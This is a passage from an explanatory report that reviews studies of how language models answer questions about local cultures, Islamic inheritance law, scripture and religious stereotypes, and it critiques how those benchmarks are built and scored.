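The language of a question also gives the model context. A question in Bangla resembles text that Bengalis write for one another, while the same question in English resembles text written for readers anywhere. The model is therefore more likely to give a custom's local meaning in Bangla and a more widely known meaning in English, an effect similar to overshadowing.

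These two effects can oppose each other, which may explain why the studies disagree, though neither study tested this explanation. The questions about nine countries name both the country and the park or war, so there is little to misinterpret, and the language with the most documents has the advantage. Questions about customs and beliefs leave more room for interpretation, so the cue from the language may matter more. Still, asking in a local language does not guarantee an answer based on the local culture. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work that found a Western slant even in models trained only on Arabic, and traced part of it to the contents of Arabic Wikipedia.

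### How much inconsistency is guessing

Mosolova and Seddah report that the average model answered 52% of the questions correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Guessing could produce a similar figure, so the 52% doesn't establish that the models' knowledge depends on language. The models' average accuracy was 48%. A model that knew about 30% of the answers in every language, and picked at random among the four options for the rest, would have the same accuracy and give inconsistent answers to about 57% of the questions. Real models don't guess at random, and they may favour the same wrong option in several languages, so this calculation doesn't establish that their knowledge is consistent across languages either.

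Tanwar and colleagues instead divide the number of facts a model gets right in all seven languages by the number it gets right in at least one. GPT-4 scored 63% for UNESCO sites but only 28% for leaders' years of birth. Lucky guesses lower this score too, because they gave GPT-4 only one wording of each question per language. If GPT-4 had reliably answered the same 40% of birth-year questions in every language and guessed the rest, its average accuracy would have matched the actual 55%, and its score would have been about 44%. The actual score of 28% is well below that, so some of the inconsistency on birth years does seem to come from the language.

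### The colour of a beer label

In one multiple-choice question from the quiz, Mosolova and Seddah asked in French what colour the label is on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer. The label is blue, with a pink elephant on it. All 30 models got the question wrong.

Software calculated the probability each model assigned to each of the four options as a continuation of the question and counted the most probable one as the model's answer, so the models did not write anything. They gave the highest probability to a wrong colour, but the published results don't show which. If pink was an option, it would have been a plausible mistake, because descriptions of the beer tend to mention the elephant rather than the background. It would also have looked right to anyone who vaguely remembered the bottle. The confusion would be within one culture, but it would work much like substitution, because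 a familiar association would replace a local detail.

Such a test is easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the right answer is always among the four options. A model that can answer 47% of the questions and picks at random on the rest could score 60%. Someone who types the question into a chatbot supplies no options, and the model may fail to produce an answer that it would have picked from a list. Liu and colleagues' results on little-known facts suggest that such failures are common.

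Multiple-choice scores can also be too low. Chatbots normally receive messages in a fixed format that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. When Mosolova and Seddah added this format to the French versions of the 3,300 questions, without changing the questions or options, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 66% to 75%, while Qwen3.5 27B's fell from 50% to 35%. Since formatting alone can move a score by 15 points, small differences between models on such a test are weak evidence of how they answer in conversation.

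A more serious limitation for studying substitution is that multiple-choice questions can reveal it only if one of the wrong options is what people in a more dominant culture would say. A model could score 97% on the location of national parks and still describe a Bengali wedding as though it took place in Delhi. None of these studies scored the same questions as both multiple choice and free text, so there is no direct measure of how well results in one format predict results in the other. The multiple-choice results are reasonable evidence about whether models can recognise well-documented facts in different languages, but weak evidence about what they write when asked about a custom.

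### Accurate outlines without local detail

Free-text answers can also leave out local content without replacing it with content from another culture. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had experts rate short descriptions of political and social issues in 15 countries, generated in 2025 by the free versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The experts generally found the descriptions sound on institutions but thin on the events and people that dominate local debate.

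The answers about Romania's hospitals, for example, correctly described low spending, staff shortages and informal payments, but largely left out the hospital fires, the infection scandals and the patients who had to buy their own supplies. Answers about French secularism explained the constitutional principle and mentioned disputes over headscarves, but often omitted the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on face coverings. On West Papua, a region of Indonesia with a long-running independence movement, chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" without conveying the extent of the allegations against the security forces.

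The pattern doesn't simply favour rich countries. Egypt was among the five countries with the highest overall ratings, and several chatbots described the treatment of gay and transgender Egyptians in detail, including police entrapment online and forced medical examinations. Dragomir and colleagues attribute this detail to decades of international reporting. Mexico, Argentina and Indonesia had the lowest overall ratings, at or just below 3.88 out of 5, while the top five were all above 4.10. Differences this small are hard to interpret when separate panels of experts judged different topics, but the omissions the experts noted are specific enough to be informative without the ratings.

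### Whether one answer can stand for a country

All these tests compare a model's answer with a reference answer, but a culture may have more than one correct answer. Bangladesh celebrates the Bengali new year on 14 April, but in the Indian state of West Bengal it usually falls on 15 April, because Bangladesh reformed its calendar. A test that accepts only the 14th would mark a correct answer for Kolkata as wrong. Geography questions can have the same problem. One sample question in Tanwar and colleagues' test asks where the Wuyi Mountains National Park is, and the expected answer is Fujian, but the park also extends into the neighbouring province of Jiangxi.

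Hasan and colleagues recorded some of this variation. Their annotators labelled 224 of the 717 items as familiar only in certain regions or social groups, and 48 as contested, meaning that communities or generations interpret them differently. The researchers also scored how fully and evenly each answer covered the recognised viewpoints, on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT as the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro's English answers averaged 0.59 on items with a settled local meaning and 0.47 on contested ones. Models therefore seem to do worse when a question has more than one local answer, although the comparison includes only 48 contested items. Hasan and colleagues warn against treating their own annotations as the only valid account of Bengali culture.

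A model's average score for a whole region depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask. In Mosolova and Seddah's larger set of 8,640 French questions, models from European developers averaged 57% on questions about Africa and 52% on questions about Europe. The African questions included well-known subjects such as Ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones included French cheeses and half-forgotten comedians. A model could therefore do well on the African questions without knowing anything about how a family in Lagos holds a wedding.

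## Errors about scripture and religious law

Most published tests of answers about scripture and religious law concern Islam. In these tests, the stronger models rarely seem to invent scripture, but they often misstate what a particular book or school of law requires.

### Five kinds of error

The examples in the table below come from two studies. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on inheritance law. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbots' answers to everyday questions about Islam. A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, and Sahih Muslim is one of the most respected hadith collections.

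| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented text | The verse or saying does not exist | Llama 3 quoted a made-up hadith, "The full brother inherits the full brother's inheritance" |
| Altered quotation | The answer changes, merges or cuts short a real text | Llama 3 apparently merged two verses of the Qur'an |
| False attribution | The answer credits a text or ruling to the wrong book, scholar or school | Gemini 2.5 answered a question about the Maliki school with Shafi'i reasoning |
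| Missing reference | The answer gives no exact location for the text | Chatbots wrote "Reported in Sahih Muslim" without a hadith number |
| Disputed ruling given as settled | The answer presents one of several accepted views as the only one | DeepSeek answered too confidently about insurance, on which scholars disagree |

It can be hard to tell an invented text from an altered one. In a case about a woman survived by her husband, two sons and two daughters, Llama 3 quoted a verse that assigns "a quarter of what they earned" and cited it as Qur'an 4:32. Bouchekif and colleagues call the verse entirely fabricated. But the real verse 4:32 gives men and women each a share of what they have earned, and a quarter is one of the shares that 4:12 assigns to husbands and wives. The model probably combined the two verses. Anyone who looked up the reference would find similar words, which could make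 the false verse more convincing.

An accurate quotation can also mislead. In *MAWARITH*, Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the dead person's parents inherit and four half-sisters are also alive. Some models gave the mother a third of the estate and quoted a line of Qur'an 4:11 that grants a mother a third. The verse goes on to reduce her share to a sixth if the dead person had siblings, but the models ignored that condition.

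### A test across seven schools of law

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of Islamic law. A specialist read 38 legal texts from the past 1,200 years and wrote 271 questions with answers. The texts belong to the four main Sunni schools, the small Zahiri school, and the Twelver and Zaydi branches of Shi'i Islam. The researchers expanded this material into 718 questions of 13 types.

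The simplest types of question ask who wrote a book, when, and whether it discusses a certain topic. Others ask which jurists the author cites, what conditions a contract must meet, or how two rules differ. The types the researchers rated most difficult ask why a rule exists or how it applies to a new situation. Each prompt supplied details such as the book's title, author, school and page number, but not the page itself, and the models could not look anything up.

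OpenAI's o3 compared each answer with the specialist's and marked it correct, partly correct, incorrect or declined. Every incorrect answer counted as a hallucination, as did any partly correct answer that contained something invented. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025. The table shows their results when the prompt included a few example answers.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination, overall | Hallucination, listing conditions | Hallucination, comparing rules | False premises accepted |
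|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 21% | 35% | 29% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 19% | 47% | 24% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 28% | 47% | 43% | 8% |
| Grok 4 | 62% | 28% | 59% | 48% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54% | 34% | 68% | 48% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49% | 38% | 65% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 32% | 53% | 43% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33% | 59% | 76% | 76% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 57% | 74% | 67% | 73% |

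Elmahjub and colleagues put Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama 4 in a middle tier, with hallucination rates of 27% to 38%. They report average rates of 50% to 70% on questions that involve listing conditions or comparing rules, but the nine models in their table average 58% on conditions and 47% on comparisons. There were only 34 questions about conditions and 21 about comparisons, so one answer shifts a model's rate by about 3 percentage points on conditions and 5 on comparisons.

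The overall figures weight the 13 question types equally, so five questions on differences between schools count as much as 267 on whether a book discusses a topic. If every question counts equally, GPT-5 was fully correct on about 77% and hallucinated on about 17%. That isn't necessarily a fairer measure, because the 267 questions seem very easy. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 98% of them right, possibly because the correct answer was nearly always yes.

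The models did better on some of the question types that the researchers considered hardest. When asked for the reason behind a rule, they hallucinated in 23% of answers on average. A reason can be worded correctly in many ways, whereas a list of conditions has to match the one in the book. The researchers also favoured texts that are less common online, so that models could not repeat memorised passages. A list from one such book may appear only once in the training text, and the singleton bound predicts that models will invent answers about such facts. The models would probably make fewer mistakes about popular handbooks.

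The 83 questions about which jurists a book cites test false attribution most directly. The average hallucination rate on these questions was 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 24%, partly because it declined to answer 27% of them. Across all question types combined, no model declined more than 4% of the time.

Accuracy also varies between schools of Islamic law. Elmahjub and colleagues cite FiqhQA, an earlier test of 960 questions about worship, in which GPT-4o answered 56% of Hanafi questions correctly but only 37% of Maliki ones. They attribute the gap to training text that draws disproportionately on certain websites. GPT-4o also did better in English (46%) than in Arabic (28%), although the questions came from an encyclopedia published in Arabic.

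### How the reference answers affect the results

In one published example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the conditions of a *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. They specified the view of Abu Hanifa, founder of the Hanafi school, as given in a handbook by the jurist al-Quduri. The reference answer lists six conditions. Claude gave two that are not on the list: that the goods be available, and that the contract name a place of delivery. The researchers marked both as hallucinated.

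Both conditions exist in Hanafi law. The *Hidaya*, a standard twelfth-century Hanafi manual, requires the goods to be available from the contract until delivery. It also lists the place of delivery among Abu Hanifa's own conditions for goods that are costly to transport. Claude may have failed to reproduce the page, and its answer was incomplete in other ways, but it did not invent these two conditions. A Hanafi scholar might accept other answers that the test counts as hallucinations, though it is not known how many.

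To check the marking, two experts in Islamic law independently graded 140 answers, and their agreement was good, at 0.73 after allowing for chance. But they used the same reference answers, which came from a single specialist, so a gap in a reference answer would lead all the graders to make the same mistake.

Some published figures also conflict with the scoring rules. With example answers in the prompt, GPT-5 was incorrect on 24% of the questions about legal maxims but hallucinated on only 6%, which is impossible if every incorrect answer counts as a hallucination. The ranking of the models is probably sound, since the differences between the best and the worst are very large, but the exact rates are less reliable.

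### Questions built on a mistake

The 718 questions include 51 with a false premise. One describes the *Bada'i al-Sana'i*, a famous Hanafi work, as Maliki and asks how it reflects Maliki methods. Another states that a marriage is invalid without four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three are present, but Hanafi law requires only two men, or one man and two women. A model that accepts this premise could wrongly tell a couple that they aren't married.

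Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the 51 false premises, while GPT-OSS 120B accepted 44. According to the paper's summary, six of the nine models accepted more than 40%, but the results show only five. The researchers report that models with lower overall scores accepted more false premises, with a correlation of −0.87. Part of this correlation arises because the same 51 questions count towards the overall score.

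The mistake is about a book's school, author or period in 45 of these questions, and about the law itself in only six. The results are therefore good evidence that some models accept false statements about books, but weak evidence of how often a model would correct someone who has misunderstood a ruling.

### Everyday questions to chatbots

Akbar and colleagues gave a milder picture in July 2026. Participants in Australia and the United Kingdom put questions to chatbots of their choice, which were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI. The researchers wrote 50 questions, including what the Qur'an teaches about honesty, whether Islam allows music, and what breaks *wudu*, the ritual washing before prayer. They based their conclusions on the 25 that had complete responses.

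Missing hadith numbers, unnamed scholars and blended scholarly opinions were common in the answers. Overconfidence was occasional, and citations that looked invented were rare. The study gives only these labels, not percentages. Out of 5, the chatbots scored about 4.4 for interpreting the Qur'an but only 2.1 for legal reasoning and 2.3 for handling differences between schools. ChatGPT scored 4.7 for fluency and 3.0 for the completeness of its citations.

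The chatbots also made factual errors. In one explanation of how to recite the Qur'an, a chatbot misread the letter *nun* as having no vowel and applied the wrong pronunciation rules. A beginner would struggle to notice this kind of mistake, even though it is easy to prove.

Much of the difference from *IslamicLegalBench* comes from the questions. Thousands of web pages explain what Islam teaches about honesty, but few give the contract conditions listed on a particular page of an old law book. The models differed too. Elmahjub and colleagues included small and weak models and did not let any of them search, while Akbar and colleagues studied consumer chatbots, some of which probably looked up sources. The 2026 study does not say which version of each chatbot people used.

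The two studies also define their terms differently. *IslamicLegalBench* counts naming the wrong century for a book as a hallucination. Akbar and colleagues reserve "potential citation hallucination" for references that look authentic but lack the details needed to trace them. They may therefore not have proved any citation false, and they may have missed some that were. A sentence like "The Prophet said that kindness is part of faith" is very hard to disprove when the answer names no collection or number.

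The finding about overconfidence is weaker still. The study's main example is DeepSeek's answers on insurance, but the insurance question belongs to one of the sets the researchers said they had left out. The two studies do agree that the models are weak on legal detail.

Question format also affects the results. On IslamicMMLU, a multiple-choice test of over 10,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 89.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.2%, according to figures quoted by Akbar and colleagues. The same models averaged 68% and 66% on *IslamicLegalBench*, where they had to write their own answers. The two tests use different questions, so format explains only part of this gap.

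### A widow's share

In Islamic inheritance law, a single wrong condition can make an otherwise sound answer wrong. The Qur'an gives a widow a quarter of her husband's estate if he left no children and an eighth if he did.

Suppose a man leaves a wife, a son, a daughter and $240,000 after debts and bequests. The wife receives an eighth, so seven eighths remain. A son receives twice as much as a daughter, so he takes two thirds of the remainder (7/8 × 2/3 = 7/12) and she takes one third (7/8 × 1/3 = 7/24). The table compares these shares with an answer that gives the wife a quarter, which is her share when the husband leaves no children.

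| Heir | Correct share | Correct amount | Share with the wrong rule | Wrong amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 1/8 | $30,000 | 1/4 | $60,000 |
| Son | 7/12 | $140,000 | 1/2 | $120,000 |
| Daughter | 7/24 | $70,000 | 1/4 | $60,000 |

Both answers add up to the whole estate. The wrong one could cite the right verse, divide the remainder correctly between the children and read just as well, and its fractions are simpler. But it gives the widow twice her share and the children $30,000 too little.

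ALLaM, an Arabic model from Saudi Arabia, made a very similar mistake in the 2025 test. Bouchekif and colleagues asked it about a man who left a wife, a daughter, a mother, a sister and 24,000 in cash. It gave the wife an eighth and put the amount at 6,000. The researchers classified this as an arithmetic error, because an eighth of 24,000 is 3,000. But 6,000 is a quarter, and ALLaM had also written that there was no child, so it seems more likely to have confused the two rules than to have divided badly.

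The $30,000 share is not correct for every Muslim family. Twelver Shi'i law traditionally excludes a widow from inheriting land, so if the $240,000 is the value of a farm, she may be entitled to much less.

### Tests of inheritance law

To solve a case, a model must first work out who inherits, since close relatives exclude more distant ones. It then assigns the fixed shares and gives any remainder to the relatives entitled to it. Sometimes the fixed shares add up to more than the estate. For example, a father and mother with a sixth each, a wife with an eighth and four daughters with two thirds between them would receive 27/24 of the estate. Jurists then reduce all the shares in proportion, so the wife receives 3/27, or a ninth. If the fixed shares fall short and nobody is entitled to the remainder, the relatives other than the husband or wife divide what is left.

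The 2025 test had 1,000 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, each with six options, based on published religious rulings. OpenAI's o3 answered 93.4% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90.6% and GPT-4.5 74.0%. The other four models (Llama 3, Mistral Saba and the Arabic models Fanar and ALLaM) scored between 42.9% and 48.8%. GPT-4.5 fell from 86.8% on the easier half of the questions to 61.2% on the harder half, while o3 fell only from 94.4% to 92.4%. Another Gemini model drafted the questions before experts reviewed them, which may have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a little.

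Models sometimes chose the correct answer but reasoned incorrectly. The researchers read the explanations for 40 correct answers and found basic errors in 27.5% of ALLaM's, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of Llama 3's. The invented hadith about the full brother supported a correct answer. Gemini's explanations of its correct answers were sound, but it sometimes stopped too soon on other questions. For a man who left a wife and a sister, it gave the wife a quarter of the estate and the sister half, and left the remaining quarter unassigned. The sister should have received three quarters.

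Where jurists disagree, all the models gave the majority view and left out accepted minority views. The tests partly encourage this. *MAWARITH*, a set of 12,500 Arabic cases, counts only the majority opinion as correct, so a model that gave a recognised minority ruling would lose points.

*MAWARITH* has no multiple-choice options. Models must list the heirs and calculate every share. Each part of the answer receives a score between 0 and 1, and the total is

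score = 0.3 × heirs + 0.3 × initial shares + 0.1 × adjustment + 0.3 × final shares

The adjustment part covers whether the shares need reducing or increasing, and it counts only if the heirs and initial shares are all correct. A share counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of the right one. If that means a tenth of the estate, as the published formula implies, the rule is very lenient. In the example above, all three shares are wrong, by 0.125 for the wife, 0.083 for the son and 0.042 for the daughter, but only the wife's would count as wrong. The answer would still score 0.7 in total, with 0.3 for the heirs, 0.2 for the initial shares, nothing for the adjustment and 0.2 for the final shares.

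The scores are therefore much higher than the share of cases solved. Bouchekif and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the 500 test cases, but it identified exactly the right heirs in only 78% of them, so it can't have solved more than that. Qwen3-32B scored highest of the open models, at 0.44, and got both the heirs and the initial shares right in 12% of cases. The open models often wrongly let distant relatives inherit, such as a brother when the dead person had a son.

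Sixteen teams competed on the *MAWARITH* cases in March 2026. *QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly et al., 2026) lists eight scores, from 0.742 to 0.935. The best system retrieved related material before answering. The runner-up used a language model only to read the question, while ordinary software applied the law and did the arithmetic. GPT-5.4 Thinking, prompted without such help, scored 0.84, lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the teams wrote their own prompts and the answers had to follow a strict format, so the comparison is a poor measure of which model knows more law.

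Most of the 500 cases are also fairly simple. In 456 of them the shares need no adjustment, and only five involve a surplus to redistribute. The test leaves out unborn heirs, missing persons and several deaths in succession, which the organisers plan to cover in a later edition. An online inheritance calculator produced the reference shares, so a family that entered its relatives correctly could get the right answer in these cases without a language model.

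### The Bible

Tests of how accurately models quote the Bible are much smaller. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) summarises an experiment with six scenarios. The largest models, including Llama 405B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, reproduced verses and whole chapters accurately. Medium-sized models sometimes paraphrased or combined translations, and small ones often mixed up translations or invented text.

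Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store everything it learns, which would explain why the smaller models did worse. But six scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate, and the models are now about two years old.

*Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge* has 881 multiple-choice questions about the meaning of 200 verses and a separate task of identifying verses. It also sorts the verses into four levels by how predictable their wording is to a language model, so researchers can check whether mistakes cluster in the less familiar passages. The same design would suit a test of the Bible.

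Other studies examine how models interpret the Bible. In *Testing AI as a Rational Theologian* (2025), Trepczyński reports on conversations with chatbots in 2023 and 2024 and concludes that the chatbots based on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 interpreted Biblical passages correctly. For The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, seven scholars rated seven AI products' answers to seven common questions, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?". DeepSeek R1 received the highest ratings and Meta's Llama generally the lowest, according to the Biblical Recorder, a Baptist newspaper.

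The Gospel Coalition is an evangelical organisation, and its ratings on this benchmark partly measure agreement with its theology. They are therefore not a reliable measure of how accurately a model quotes the Gospels.

### Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and Buddhist texts

There seem to be no comparable published tests of Jewish law or of Hindu, Sikh or Buddhist texts, though small ones may exist. Research groups in Qatar led most of the work on Islamic law described above, so the gap may reflect who has built tests more than how well models know each tradition. The Islamic results are a poor guide to how models handle other traditions, because different texts lead to different mistakes.

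The *Shulchan Aruch*, the most widely used code of Jewish law, combines the rulings of Joseph Karo, which many Sephardi Jews follow, with notes by Moses Isserles on Ashkenazi practice. A model could quote the book accurately and still credit one man's ruling to the other. Popular versions of the Hindu epic *Ramayana* say that Lakshmana drew a protective line around Sita's hut. This episode does not appear in Valmiki's Sanskrit poem, so a model that attributed it to Valmiki would make an error that many readers would not question.

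Loose translations complicate testing on Buddhist texts. "We are what we think" is a well-known English rendering of the opening of the *Dhammapada*, but the Pali text is closer to "Mind precedes all mental states". A fair test would need a list of accepted translations. The Sikh scripture, the *Guru Granth Sahib*, may be the easiest to test for exact references, because its standard editions all have the same 1,430 pages and anyone can look up a line by page number.

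## How models portray religions, and when they leave religion out

A model can be accurate about a religion's doctrine and still be unfair to its followers. It may link them with violence, attribute another faith's prohibitions to them, or advise a grieving believer without mentioning religion. Researchers have measured all of these patterns, but how they chose and scored the questions makes some of the best-known results look weaker.

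### Muslims and violence

In 2021, Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou reported a strong stereotype of Muslims as violent in GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued the text it received. According to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), 66% of its continuations about Muslims referred to terrorism, assault or other violence. The figure was 5% to 15% for Christians, Jews, Buddhists and other groups. Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?* that describing Muslims as "hard-working" in the prompt made violent continuations rarer but did not eliminate them.

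Developers later trained models to avoid openly biased text. Babak Hemmatian and Lav Varshney found in 2022 that the association between Muslims and violence still appeared when a prompt contained common Muslim names. A test that uses only the word "Muslim" could therefore miss the association.

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The test used 105 pairs about religion in each of six languages. GPT-4o mini picked the less stereotyped sentence about 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about 68% of the time, picked the more stereotyped sentence about 16% of the time, and otherwise gave no usable answer. But the prompt asked which sentence was "more socially acceptable", and a model that answers this correctly could still write a story in which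 the terrorist is a Muslim.

The researchers also ran GPT-4o mini on IndiBias, a test of Indian stereotypes in which the model chooses whether a flattering or an unflattering scenario about a religious group is more plausible. They scored the answers with Elo ratings, a ranking method from chess, and subtracted each group's rating for flattering scenarios from its rating for unflattering ones. The difference was highest for Shia Muslims (28.9), Sunni Muslims (23.3), Jains (16.8) and Parsis, a Zoroastrian community (16.5). It was negative for Hindus (−13.0), Sufis (−10.1), Sikhs (−9.3), Christians (−5.0) and Bohra Muslims (−1.2), which means that the model rated the flattering scenarios about these groups as more plausible.

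Shankar and colleagues' conclusion that models misrepresent religious minorities in particular is only partly right, since Sikhs, Christians and Bohras are also minorities in India. Most Bohras are Shia, so a group's name seems to matter as much as its religion. The gaps may also be small in practice. If the researchers used the usual Elo scale, a lead of 29 points means winning about 54% of comparisons.

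Few studies of bias in AI have examined religion closely. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) puts them at 0.2% of more than 12,000 papers. Two general stereotype tests, BBQ and StereoSet, include religion, but according to *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in leading models, neither is calibrated to measure links between religion and violence.

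### Rules credited to the wrong religion

Hossain and colleagues tested whether models connect everyday rules with the right religion. Their data set, BRAND, contains 2,417 norms in Bengali and English from Islam, Hinduism, Christianity and Buddhism. They classed 1,640 norms as specific to one religion and 777 as general, meaning that several religions share them. In one task, a model read one of the religion-specific norms and had to name the religion most associated with it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Bengali, then in English. Random guessing would score 25%.

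| Model | Islam | Hinduism | Christianity | Buddhism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99 / 96 | 73 / 85 | 59 / 74 | 48 / 76 |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 99 / 95 | 58 / 71 | 45 / 81 | 47 / 61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99 / 85 | 59 / 71 | 50 / 94 | 41 / 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99 / 92 | 84 / 84 | 67 / 87 | 60 / 74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92 / 93 | 81 / 81 | 70 / 80 | 61 / 75 |

The published English scores for Gemini duplicate Mistral Saba's. The table replaces them with figures calculated from the paper's separate results for encouraged, permitted and forbidden practices.

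The scores for Islam are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "Islam" would get 100% in that column. Hossain and colleagues also report which religion the models named when they were wrong, which makes it possible to estimate how often they gave each answer. In Bengali, Mistral Saba answered "Islam" for about 57% of the norms, although only 28% were Islamic. About half of its "Islam" answers were wrong. The researchers call this a bias toward Islam, but the models are attributing other religions' norms to Islam, which doesn't show that they favour it.

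On the general norms, the religion Gemma wrongly chose most often changed with the language. The correct answer for these 777 norms was that several religions share them. The published percentages imply that Gemma wrongly tied 93 of them to one religion in Bengali, choosing Islam for 83, and 276 in English, choosing Christianity for 200. Gemma is a small model, and Gemini made only about seven such errors in Bengali, too few to reveal a preference.

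Most Bengali speakers are Muslim, and much of the world's English text comes from countries with Christian majorities. When a model is uncertain, it may default to the religion that appears most often in its training text in the language of the question, much as a frequent fact can overshadow a rarer one. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers did not examine any model's training text.

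Such mistakes could make Islam look more restrictive than it is. In Bengali, Mistral Saba recognised all the Islamic taboos but only 20% of the Christian ones, and it attributed to Islam most of the Christian norms it got wrong. The models also exaggerated what followers of a religion are expected to do. When given the religion and asked whether a practice was encouraged, merely permitted or taboo, every model correctly classified fewer than 15% of the merely permitted practices in English. In more than 90% of these errors, the model labelled the practice as encouraged. In Bengali, the models more often erred in the other direction, toward "permitted".

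ChatGPT and DeepSeek wrote about 70% of the norms, and two graduates in religion and culture checked the full set. The reference answers may therefore reflect other models' ideas about religion. One norm also mentions *mahr*, the gift that a Muslim groom promises his bride, so a model can link it with Islam without understanding religious rules. Another forbids charging interest on a loan, as medieval Christian law also did. These problems less easily explain the large swing between Bengali and English, since the norms were the same in both languages.

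### Comparing models with opinion polls

Shankar and colleagues also compared models' answers with public opinion in 12 Asian countries and territories, including India, Japan, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. They used surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each model received the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to every option. They then compared these probabilities with the shares of people who had chosen each option, using this score:

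representativeness = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W is the average number of steps the model's probability must move along the list of options to match the survey. Suppose 84% of people call religion very important, 11% fairly important, 3% not very important and 2% not at all important. If a model puts all its probability on "very important", W is 0.11 × 1 + 0.03 × 2 + 0.02 × 3, or 0.23. The score is 1 − 0.23 ÷ 3, or about 92%, even though the model assigns no probability to the answers the other 16% gave.

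The results by subject were as follows.

| Subject of the question | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| Age, gender, income, region and similar traits | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Other subjects | 92.8% | 89.5% |

Shankar and colleagues report that the models scored about 5 points lower on religious questions than on "non-religious" ones. But the non-religious scores they quote, 95.2% and 94.6%, are the same as the scores for government and politics, the subject on which both models did best. Neither model scored lowest on religion. Religious questions barely differed from the rest on the paper's two main measures, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance. The published survey scores describe whole populations, so they don't show whether models match Muslims or Buddhists less well than Hindus. The paper's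 evidence about particular minorities comes from the test of plausible scenarios.

Asking in a local language brought the answers closer to the survey in all three examples that the researchers tabulate, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With Sinhala prompts instead of English ones, Gemma 3 12B's divergence from opinion in Sri Lanka fell from 0.47 to 0.32. Korean prompts reduced Mistral 7B's divergence in South Korea from 0.53 to 0.48, and Chinese prompts reduced Llama 3.2 1B's in Taiwan from 0.88 to 0.81. The Hellinger distance, which measures the same kind of mismatch, fell by 0.02 in Sri Lanka and not at all in the other two. Telling a model it was a citizen of the country also moved its answers toward the survey.

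The figures for Taiwan are hard to reconcile. On a question with five options, a divergence of 0.88 would limit representativeness to about 0.8, yet the published score is 0.95. The two figures probably come from different sets of questions. A reader who saw only the 0.95 score would think the model matched Taiwanese opinion almost perfectly.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that alignment scores can flip entirely with the format of the prompt and the choice of questions, a finding that Shankar and colleagues cite. This problem also affects comparisons between local languages and English, because a Sinhala question differs from the English one in wording as well as language. Researchers would have to try several wordings in each language to separate the two effects. In the French quiz discussed earlier, a change of format alone moved one model's score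 by 15 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points on religion is weak evidence of a lasting difference.

A mismatch between a model's answers and a poll is not always an error either. Pew asked Indians how important it was to stop women in their community from marrying outside their religion, and most called it very important. A model that favors another option when asked for its own answer makes no false claim about India. The same answer would be wrong if the question were what most Indians think, but the audit did not ask models to describe public opinion.

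### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues tested a situation closer to ordinary use, in which a person thinking of converting asks a chatbot for its thoughts. The simulated user had belonged to one religion for life and felt drawn to another. The study covered 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, and all 182 possible moves from one to another. The researchers put each move to 20 models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 then rated the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

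News reports drew opposite conclusions. The headline of Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) contradicts that of Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026). The paper supports the first if "favour" means the balance between joining and leaving, which it calculates as

directional preference = average rating for joining − average rating for leaving

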